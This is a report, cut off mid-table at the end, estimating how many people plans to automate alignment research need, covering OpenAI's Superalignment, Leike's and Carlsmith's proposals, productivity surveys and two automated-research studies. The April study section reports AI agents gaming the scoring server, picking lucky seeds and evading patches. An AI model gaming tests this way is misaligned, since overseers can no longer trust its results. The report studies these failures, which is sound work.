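# How many people, with what skills, plans to automate alignment research require

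## The plans and the staff numbers they give

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on checking whether they do. It concerns a system's motives, not its skill or morals. A well-aligned system can still fail at a task because it lacks the skill, and it can also help someone do harm. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of a system that runs a phishing campaign exactly as a scammer wants. Researchers in the field train models on human judgments, write tests that tempt models to misbehave, read records of what models did, and study the computations inside them (interpretability). Much of their work is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing code, running experiments, and looking at results.

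An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research largely by itself, at about the level of a human researcher. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made building one a public goal in 2023, and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now pursue the same goal. One reason is that people can correct today's models because they can mostly tell good output from bad, but they may lose that ability once models are much more capable. The other reason is speed. Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AI systems take over the work of making AI more capable, while humans, who are slow and scarce, do all the work of making it safe, the humans probably won't have enough time.

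Automating alignment research still requires people to build the automated researcher, decide what it works on and judge whether its results hold up. Almost none of the published plans specify how many people this would take.

### From Leike's 2022 proposal to Superalignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable and well-aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, a smaller goal than fully solving the alignment problem. He called it an "alignment MVP", after the start-up term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is useful. Part of his reasoning was that alignment researchers had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and that automation would let an organisation buy computing power to do research when it could not hire fast enough.

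The same idea appeared as company strategy that August in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and then train models to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing the models' work, until AI did "almost all of the cognitive labor". The plan depends on the claim, repeated in nearly every later plan, that judging a piece of alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Leike, Schulman and Wu also conceded that the plan might fail at the start, because the least capable model able to help could already be too dangerous to use if it were misaligned. They did not estimate how many reviewers the plan would need.

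OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team to pursue the idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. It invited applications from machine-learning researchers and engineers, including people who had never worked on alignment.

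According to the announcement, those people would develop a training method that still works on tasks people find hard to evaluate. The main candidate was scalable oversight, meaning methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. For example, one model writes a program and a second model writes a critique pointing to a bug, so the person only has to decide whether the bug is real. The team would also check the resulting AI researcher for problematic behaviour and internals. Finally, it would stress-test the whole process by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and checking whether its methods caught them.

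The announcement doesn't give a headcount, but Leike gave one in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. He said the growth would come from "millions of virtual people", meaning AI labour equivalent to that many OpenAI employees.

Even one million virtual researchers would be 10,000 for each of the hundred people. Elsewhere in the interview, Leike spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years of work every week. One thousand years a week is the output of about 52,000 people, so on a natural reading the two remarks differ by roughly a factor of ten, and it seems best to treat both as rough orders of magnitude. Neither remark came with a calculation of how much work a hundred people could direct or check. Leike did acknowledge that,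 with millions of virtual researchers, people could not look at all the output in detail and would miss important bugs. Scalable oversight was supposed to make up for this.

Leike expected OpenAI to automate one type of task that everybody on the team did, then another, while people concentrated on whatever was left. To get a large gain, he wanted an automated share of 99% or 99.9%. The automated share is the fraction of alignment work that AI systems do. It is best measured in the hours people would have needed for that work, but Leike counted in tasks. He divided the work into two kinds. The first is the engineering that any machine-learning project needs, which he thought the wider industry would automate anyway. The second, which was the team's own job to automate, consists of questions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would improve scalable oversight or what to do next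 after finishing a paper.

Leike had said that an AI system could do small, self-contained tasks without pursuing any long-run goal. Filan objected that deciding what to do next seems to require having the whole four-year problem in view. Leike answered that the system could read the broader goals in its instructions, and that a person could judge whether a suggested direction looked better than their own ideas without waiting for the project to finish. That may well work, but it still needs a person to judge research directions, which is an odd task to leave out of a staffing estimate. Leike also wanted some people to stay in control permanently, following at a high level what the AI systems were trying to do, and he acknowledged that this might take very different skills from those his team had.

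The ceiling of 100 also applied to only part of OpenAI's alignment work. Half of the company's earlier alignment team worked on current models and the other half on future problems, and only the second half became Superalignment. The work on current models had spread across other teams after the success of ChatGPT, and Leike put the number of people involved at "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds". He also wanted outside auditors, because he thought a team inside OpenAI could too easily convince itself that its own system was safe. So even in 2023, counting everyone whose work the plan relied on would have given a total several times the size of the team.

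Leike worked backwards from a deadline of mid-2027. The automated researcher should be mostly done after three years, in mid-2026. After two years, the team should know which techniques it would use to align that researcher, so that the remaining work would be overwhelmingly engineering. The plan assumed that capable enough models would exist by then. His team had tried to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research, and he said it was "just not very useful".

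### What became of the team

Leike preferred automating alignment research to hiring more people because a company can buy chips faster than it can find researchers. He argued that even if automation helped capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) equally, alignment would gain more because its research community is much smaller.

Whether that is right depends on what "equally" means. If 30 people work on alignment and 300 on capabilities, giving each side 1,000 AI workers makes the two nearly even, at 1,030 against 1,300. Multiplying each side's output by ten instead leaves capabilities research ten times as large. AI workers run on computing power, so whoever allocates it decides which of these happens. On this view, the 20% pledge was a larger part of the staffing plan than the hundred humans.

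OpenAI did not keep the pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team's total computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One said that nobody had ever specified how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power delayed its more ambitious ideas.

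Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had existed for ten months, and reassigned its remaining staff, who numbered about 25 according to Kahn. The team's staffing estimate was never really tested, because the headcount stayed close to where it started and the virtual researchers did not yet exist. The episode suggests that a plan with few people is fragile because it needs someone senior enough to defend its claim on the chips. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with that standing, and they said he had played no part in directing it since November 2023.

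### The plans since 2023

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, adopted Leike's term "alignment MVP" and set a higher standard for it. In Carlsmith's essay, it means AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. The rough case for aiming at it is that if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an aligned AI researcher, which is no harder, and then finish the job with its help. People might also be able to build the AI researcher even if they could never have built the superintelligence by themselves.

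An AI researcher of that standard does not make people redundant. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", where people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. The more usual word is handover, the point at which AI systems take over primary responsibility for alignment research from people. Before that point, people could let a fully automated process run, evaluate the work as it comes out and step in only when they see a problem. Human attention need not then hold up the research, at least while things go well. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about people evaluating work that they can test by experiment or check by formal methods. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He suggests automating experimental research first and using it to help with the rest.

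The essay is unusual in treating staff as something that could run short, though Carlsmith doesn't say how many people are needed. He lists several ways to fail, including investing too little computing power, money and staff, and having too few experts in a young field to give an AI system feedback on its work. He calls such practical failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them. The shortage of experts seems especially awkward because the people who could give that feedback are largely the ones now doing the research.

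Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, and returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align superintelligence directly. Because such a model works at a human level in their own field, they can read and understand what it does. If humans could work out how to align superintelligence, so could this model.

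He thinks the goal is close, and his evidence is how his own team's work changed over 2025. At the start of that year people wrote most of the team's research code by hand; by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude could run standard procedures mostly by itself, did most of the reading of transcripts, and took the role of auditor in tests that probe other models for misbehaviour. It had also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team uses for research. What resisted was work without clear criteria of success. The team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks of that sort and, by Leike's account, made little progress. Research taste, the skill of telling in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, may be one of them. He is not very troubled by this, since decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of the time his team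 spends on research. People could go on making them while machines did the engineering. (The fraction will of course look larger once the engineering is gone.)

A footnote to the essay gives the closest thing to a staffing figure in any plan since 2023. In a late 2025 poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the managers value the tools at a gain of about 11–33% in output per remaining person. That gain is modest given that the model writes almost all the code, which suggests that writing code was not the main constraint on the research, or that the time saved went to other work, such as directing and checking the model. The poll was informal and the tools have improved a good deal since, so the result is best read as a snapshot.

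One reader of the essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If a single model, or a few closely related ones, did all the research, they might make the same subtle errors everywhere, with nobody independent left to notice. If so, a field might need more people than its daily tasks seem to require. Leike proposes having models replicate the most interesting findings many times, which should catch accidental errors but would do less against errors that all the copies share. The essay gives no headcount or deadline. Its phrase "as good as us" hints that Leike thinks Anthropic's existing team, or something like it, is enough to build the automated researcher, but he doesn't say how many people would be needed afterwards.

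OpenAI has again set dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that takes on clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The 2028 researcher is meant to work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Both goals are for AI research as a whole, and alignment is one intended use.

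The same publication gives the best available measure of how much AI labour a large lab uses. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Before June, agents ran fewer workdays than humans worked. The Superalignment figures imply at least 10,000 virtual researchers per person, more than 3,000 times OpenAI's August ratio. The comparison is loose because an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work.

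OpenAI reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI does not give the size of the research organisation, so the ratio cannot be converted into a number of people.

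This is later than Leike's 2023 timetable. He wanted an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI had an automated intern a few months after that date, with the full researcher due in 2028. The intern is still far more capable than GPT-4, and a delay of under two years is not large for a goal of this kind.

According to Transformer, Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, claims that its most advanced models have already helped to develop themselves and that this self-improvement will go on. Transformer mentions no Google DeepMind target for automating alignment research in particular, and no date or staffing figure. The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do alignment research, and no consensus on what would be good enough, which makes it hard to say when any of these plans would have reached its goal.

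Superalignment is still the only one of these plans with a figure for how many people it needs, and that figure came from an interview.

| Plan | Date | Human headcount | AI labour | Human role | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's alignment MVP and OpenAI's 2022 strategy | 2022 | Unstated | Almost all cognitive labour; quantity unstated | Reviewing AI research | Unstated |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | About 20; perhaps 30 by the end of 2023; probably never more than 100 | "Millions of virtual people"; 99–99.9% of tasks | Building and testing the automated researcher, then doing the remaining tasks and keeping control | Mid-2027 |
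| Carlsmith's alignment MVP | 2025 | Unstated | Every cognitive task, at or above top-expert level; quantity unstated | Evaluating the work and stepping in when needed, until any handover | Unstated |
| Leike's plan at Anthropic | January 2026 | Unstated | A model as good as the human team; quantity unstated | Building that model and understanding its work; perhaps keeping decisions of taste | Unstated |
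| OpenAI's automated research intern | Goal set October 2025 | Unstated | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) | Defining and steering tasks, setting priorities, judging results | September 2026; OpenAI says it met this |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Goal set October 2025 | Unstated | Unstated | Supervision | March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

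## How the degree of automation sets the number of people

Leike wanted AI systems to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research because a team's output depends on how much work is left for its people. With that much automation, he told Filan, "you have effectively 10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output". He didn't show the arithmetic. The formulas and worked examples below are this report's own calculations, based on his remarks and not on any lab's plan.

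### Output per person

Suppose a project would take people 1,000 hours without AI. If AI systems do the part that would have taken 990 hours, people have only 10 hours of work left. In the time that one project used to take, they can now finish 100. More generally, if f is the automated share, people do a fraction 1 − f of the work, and

output per person = 1 / (1 − f)

This gives a factor of 10 when 90% of the work is automated, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, which are Leike's three numbers. Automating half the work only doubles output. Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

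If a plan calls for as much research as Q people could do unaided, rearranging the formula shows that it needs Q × (1 − f) people. At high levels of automation, this number is very sensitive to f. A lab that hires for 99% automation but achieves 98% has half the people it needs.

People also have to check what the AI systems produce. Let r be the checking cost, meaning the hours of human checking for each person-hour's worth of AI work. For every hour's worth of research, people then spend 1 − f hours on the remaining tasks and r × f hours on checking, so

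output per person = 1 / ((1 − f) + rf)

At f = 0.99, output per person is 100 if checking takes no time, about 50 if r = 0.01 and about 17 if r = 0.05. Even three minutes of checking for each hour's worth of AI work (r = 0.05) limits output per person to 20, because output per person can't exceed 1/r however far automation goes.

The table gives output per person for several combinations. The numbers in brackets are the people needed to produce 1,000 years of research every week, the low end of what Leike hoped to get from automated researchers.

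| Automated share | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 (5,200 people) | 9.2 (5,700 people) | 6.9 (7,500 people) |
| 99% | 100 (520 people) | 50 (1,000 people) | 17 (3,100 people) |
| 99.9% | 1,000 (52 people) | 91 (570 people) | 20 (2,600 people) |

With r at 0.05, raising automation from 99% to 99.9% saves only about one person in seven. Staying at 99% and cutting r to 0.01 saves two in three. So once a lab has automated most of the work, reducing the human effort needed for checking can matter much more than further automation.

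### The Superalignment case

A thousand years of work a week, divided among the 100 people Superalignment expected to have at most, is 520 times normal output per person. The team could therefore spend at most 1/520, or 0.19%, of the hours that people would have needed to do the work themselves. Those hours have to cover the tasks that AI cannot do, the choice of direction and all the checking. They come to four hours for research that would take one person a year of 40-hour weeks, and 55 seconds for a day's work.

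Automating 99% of the work would not be enough. Even with no checking, 100 people would produce only about 190 years of work a week. At 99.9%, the tasks left to people would take 0.1% of the hours, leaving about 0.09% for checking, or 27 seconds for each eight-hour day of AI work. These figures assume a total of 1,000 years a week, the low end of Leike's "thousands", and a higher total would leave less time for checking.

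The plan might still have worked, but people could have examined only a tiny part of the research themselves, so the headcount of 100 depended on scalable oversight examining nearly all the rest.

### Sequence, computing power and new work

The formula measures hours of work, but more work does not always bring proportionally more progress, because some research has to happen in order. Leike pointed out that large training runs usually take a few months, so an automated researcher could not produce a much more capable successor within a week. If a one-year project includes three months of waiting for a training run, automating everything else can make it at most four times as fast. A lab can run other projects while it waits, but that helps less with a sequential plan like Leike's. In that plan, the first automated researchers would work out how to align a better version of themselves, and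 that version would then take on harder problems.

Experiments also need computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which research labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays fixed, 100 times the labour gives ten times the rate of discovery, and Superalignment's 520 times the labour gives about 23 times the rate. Cotra applies the model to research on making AI more capable. Alignment research may well depend on computing power to a different degree, since conceptual work needs few experiments and training deliberately misaligned models needs many. A lab also has to run its AI workers on chips, so adding automated researchers may leave less computing power for experiments.

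Automation also creates new work, and some of it makes the automated share look larger than it is. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If a team still works all of its usual 100 hours while AI systems add 300 hours' worth of extra experiments, the automated share is 75% and output per person is four times as high, but the team could not do its original work with fewer people. These figures also don't measure whether the extra experiments are worth anything.

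Automation also creates other new work for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes "meta-work", which includes building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of agents. Employees turned to it because they could not keep up with what their agents produced. The formula has no term for meta-work. If it took another 1% of the hours, output per person at f = 0.99 and r = 0.01 would fall from about 50 to 33.

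The formula also assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of tasks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code if people used to spend half their time on other tasks and those tasks remained a strict bottleneck. In practice, people can change the mix. One reader replied that easier coding had let their company test more product ideas, but that the company found good ones about as often as before. The amount of code produced is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers a lab could do without.

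### What staff report

The only published estimate specific to alignment teams is still the late-2025 poll of managers in *Alignment is not solved*, which implies a gain of about 11–33%. The second formula can be written as 1 / (1 − f(1 − r)), so the fraction of staff that a manager would give up equals the automated share of the work minus the work of checking it. On this reading, the tools did a net 10–25% of the teams' work. The gain may have been smaller, because a manager who had to lose a tenth of the team would presumably not choose the best tenth.

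Individual staff have given higher figures. In the August 2025 survey, engineers and researchers across Anthropic reported a productivity gain of 50% and said they used Claude in 60% of their work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, cited another staff survey that gave a gain of about fourfold. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting gains of about twelvefold with the company's internal models.

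Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no benefit from them while every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. A manager who believed this literally should have been willing to give up about three-quarters of the team to keep the tools. Less than five months earlier, the alignment managers had been willing to give up no more than a quarter. Mythos Preview was much better than the models they had then, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

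There are good reasons to distrust the surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and added that its past research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Experiments would be better evidence than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in the first half of 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) judged the new data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured gain downwards. METR had also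 cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time properly when a developer ran several agents at once. The newest experiment therefore probably underestimates the gain from AI, though the newest surveys may well overestimate it.

### Measuring the automated share directly

Another approach is to measure the share of the work that AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this as one of three figures that labs should publish. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's own figure. If Claude did that 26% of the work alone, needed no checking and contributed nothing elsewhere, output per person would rise by only 35%. This is not a good estimate of the total gain, because "leading" a task doesn't mean doing it unaided, and Claude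 also helps with work that people lead.

Counting hours of running time gives a much larger number. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, about twice the ratio that OpenAI reported for its research organisation that month. If an agent-hour were worth a person-hour, the automated share would be six-sevenths, or 86%, and output per person would be seven times as high. That is a large assumption, as it was for OpenAI's ratio.

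The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a related way of predicting when automation will go further. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) take the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, subtract one and estimate how long the result takes to double. In the simple formula without checking, output per person minus one is f/(1 − f), the amount of AI work per unit of human work. This ratio is 9 when 90% of the work is automated, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Each step takes between three and four doublings, so on a steady trend, going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as long as going from 90% to 99%.

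### Inferring the gain from the pace of progress

The most thorough recent evidence concerns how quickly Anthropic's models improve, not how much its staff produce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a small team's 11-week examination of the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed benchmark results, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

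The uncertainty is large. According to Lorica, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's two numbers and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (This is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74.) Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times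 as productive.

Cotra explains why, in three steps, starting from the assumption that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress:

1. Models improve both because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Training compute did not speed up, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four means getting three units from better methods. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate.
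2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Under the square-root model, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so the gain has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra settles on about tenfold and calls the figure very uncertain.

The required gain depends heavily on the exponent assumed in the second step. If the rate of discovery grew with labour to the power two-thirds instead of one-half, the required gain would be about three to five times. With a power of one-third, it would be 8 to 27 times. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold figure that staff report. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the tenfold figure depends on an assumed exponent and the twelvefold figure on informal self-reports, which Lifland and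 colleagues warn may be too optimistic.

Cotra also warns that a tenfold gain is like giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, not like replacing one researcher with ten, because ten people get in each other's way and do less than ten times the work of one. Anthropic probably could not have matched the gain no matter how many people it hired. So multiplying headcount by the gain probably understates how many people a lab would need to replace its AI systems.

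With that caution, each estimate of the labour gain can be converted into a net automated share and the number of people needed to produce 1,000 years of research a week.

| Estimate | Date | Output per person | Automated share, net of checking | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | August 2025 | 1.5 | 33% | 35,000 |
| Poll of Anthropic's alignment managers | Late 2025 | 1.11–1.33 | 10–25% | 39,000–47,000 |
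| Anthropic staff survey on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 | 75% | 13,000 |
| Cotra's inference from METR's estimate | November 2026 | About 10 | 90% | 5,200 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | November 2026 | About 12 | 92% | 4,300 |

The later rows probably overstate the gain for alignment research, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks and Leike's team had made little headway on automating work without clear criteria of success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026) considered its successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Even if alignment teams now had the full twelvefold gain, producing what Leike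 described would take 43 times the hundred people he expected.

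## How much human work went into the first automated studies

Surveys and economic models give only indirect estimates of how much human work automation saves. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 give more direct evidence, because AI agents did nearly all the research in them once the runs had begun. Both came at least partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers work on safety with mentors from the company. The studies were not designed to measure human labour, and neither fully records the hours people worked, but they do show which jobs people did and how long a few of them took.

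### April 2026: a weak model teaches a strong one

The first study is about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a less capable model as its teacher. The teacher stands in for people, and the student stands in for future AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A student that only copies its teacher will be no better than the teacher. Researchers want training methods that let the student learn from the teacher's flawed answers and still perform as well as if it had been trained on correct ones.

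Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They graded each training method by its "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 70% closes half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

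Two of the five authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, and the agents had about seven times as long. The agents cost about as much as the two people's time, since their $18,000 would pay for 120 hours at the $150 an hour that human researchers were paid in Anthropic's second study.

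The comparison still favours the agents in other ways. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents optimise against the test set, so the transfer tests are better evidence of what the agents had found.

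Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied the two methods it had picked out to mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The results were mixed. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an improvement of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. They suspect they drew out the model's own judgments too crudely, and they tried only one idea, so the trial is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work at scale. Somebody still had to adapt the method to Anthropic's training system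 and work out why it failed.

### The human work in the April study

Most of the reported human work came before the main run. The researchers chose the problem and how to score results. They built three sets of test tasks, removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and tried to eliminate patterns that would let a model guess the answers. In the coding set, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at each level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not indicate whether a solution was right.

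They also spent an unstated amount of time on development runs, from which they learned how much to tell the agents. A fixed workflow (propose ideas, plan, write code, run the experiment) did worse than no workflow. A large pool of specific ideas prepared in advance also did much worse than a list of vague directions. It helped to give each agent a different rough starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, by Anthropic's account, reached almost three times the human baseline, or a PGR of a little under 0.7. A few sentences of human direction seem to account for most of the remaining gain, up to 0.97.

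During the run, the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results by themselves. The researchers had a dashboard for launching and watching experiments, but they don't report how long they spent on it.

Afterwards the researchers had to deal with cheating. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked and grouped solutions by the model that had written them. Some agents tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting values of a training run) and kept whichever happened to score best. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

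None of the researchers had predicted this cheating. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries and used the mathematics and coding sets only for transfer tests, because the chat task was harder to game. They probably could not have budgeted for this work in advance.

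They report spending "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they don't say how many hours they spent. The only human time they quantify is the seven days the two people spent tuning. If the five authors averaged four full-time weeks each on the whole project, which is only an assumption, they put in 800 hours, the same as the agents.

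### August 2026: ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten research problems instead of one. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

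For each failure, the process went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. AI monitors read the code, checked it against the paper and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by training on test data.
4. The agent trained a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
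5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. Each method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The average was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on any one of the benchmarks. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents.

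The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the smallest share for sycophancy and the largest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods from several runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, and six human proposals closed an average of 20%. The paper's chart labels two of the six, at 51% and 68%. Those two account for the whole human average, so the other four probably scored close to zero. In the run shown on the same chart, the agents' best method scored 82%, about a fifth better than the best human proposal.

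That is a much smaller lead than 85 against 20. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, each informed by earlier results, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the two results as directly comparable. They also note that researchers at leading labs might have done better.

The costs differ more clearly. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, a team of five agents took an average of 8.6 hours, or 43 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea. At the study's figure of $4 an hour to run an agent, that comes to about $170, excluding the cost of the chips used for training. A human idea could cost up to $1,200.

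Reports of the tests on larger models give two different size ratios, and both are correct because the ratio varied by failure. For deception, the researchers moved the method from a model with two billion parameters to one 4.5 times as large. The ratio was largest for power seeking, at 4.7, and smallest for jailbreaks, at 1.8. The gains held up in every case. Because these models are still small, the researchers also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger ones, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten of the failures that they scored together in those runs.

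The test closest to a lab's real work used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is probably the most impressive result in either study, but the researchers measured only ten failures and did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

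### The human work in the August study

People did some of the same jobs as in April, but AI took over more of the routine supervision.

| Stage | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
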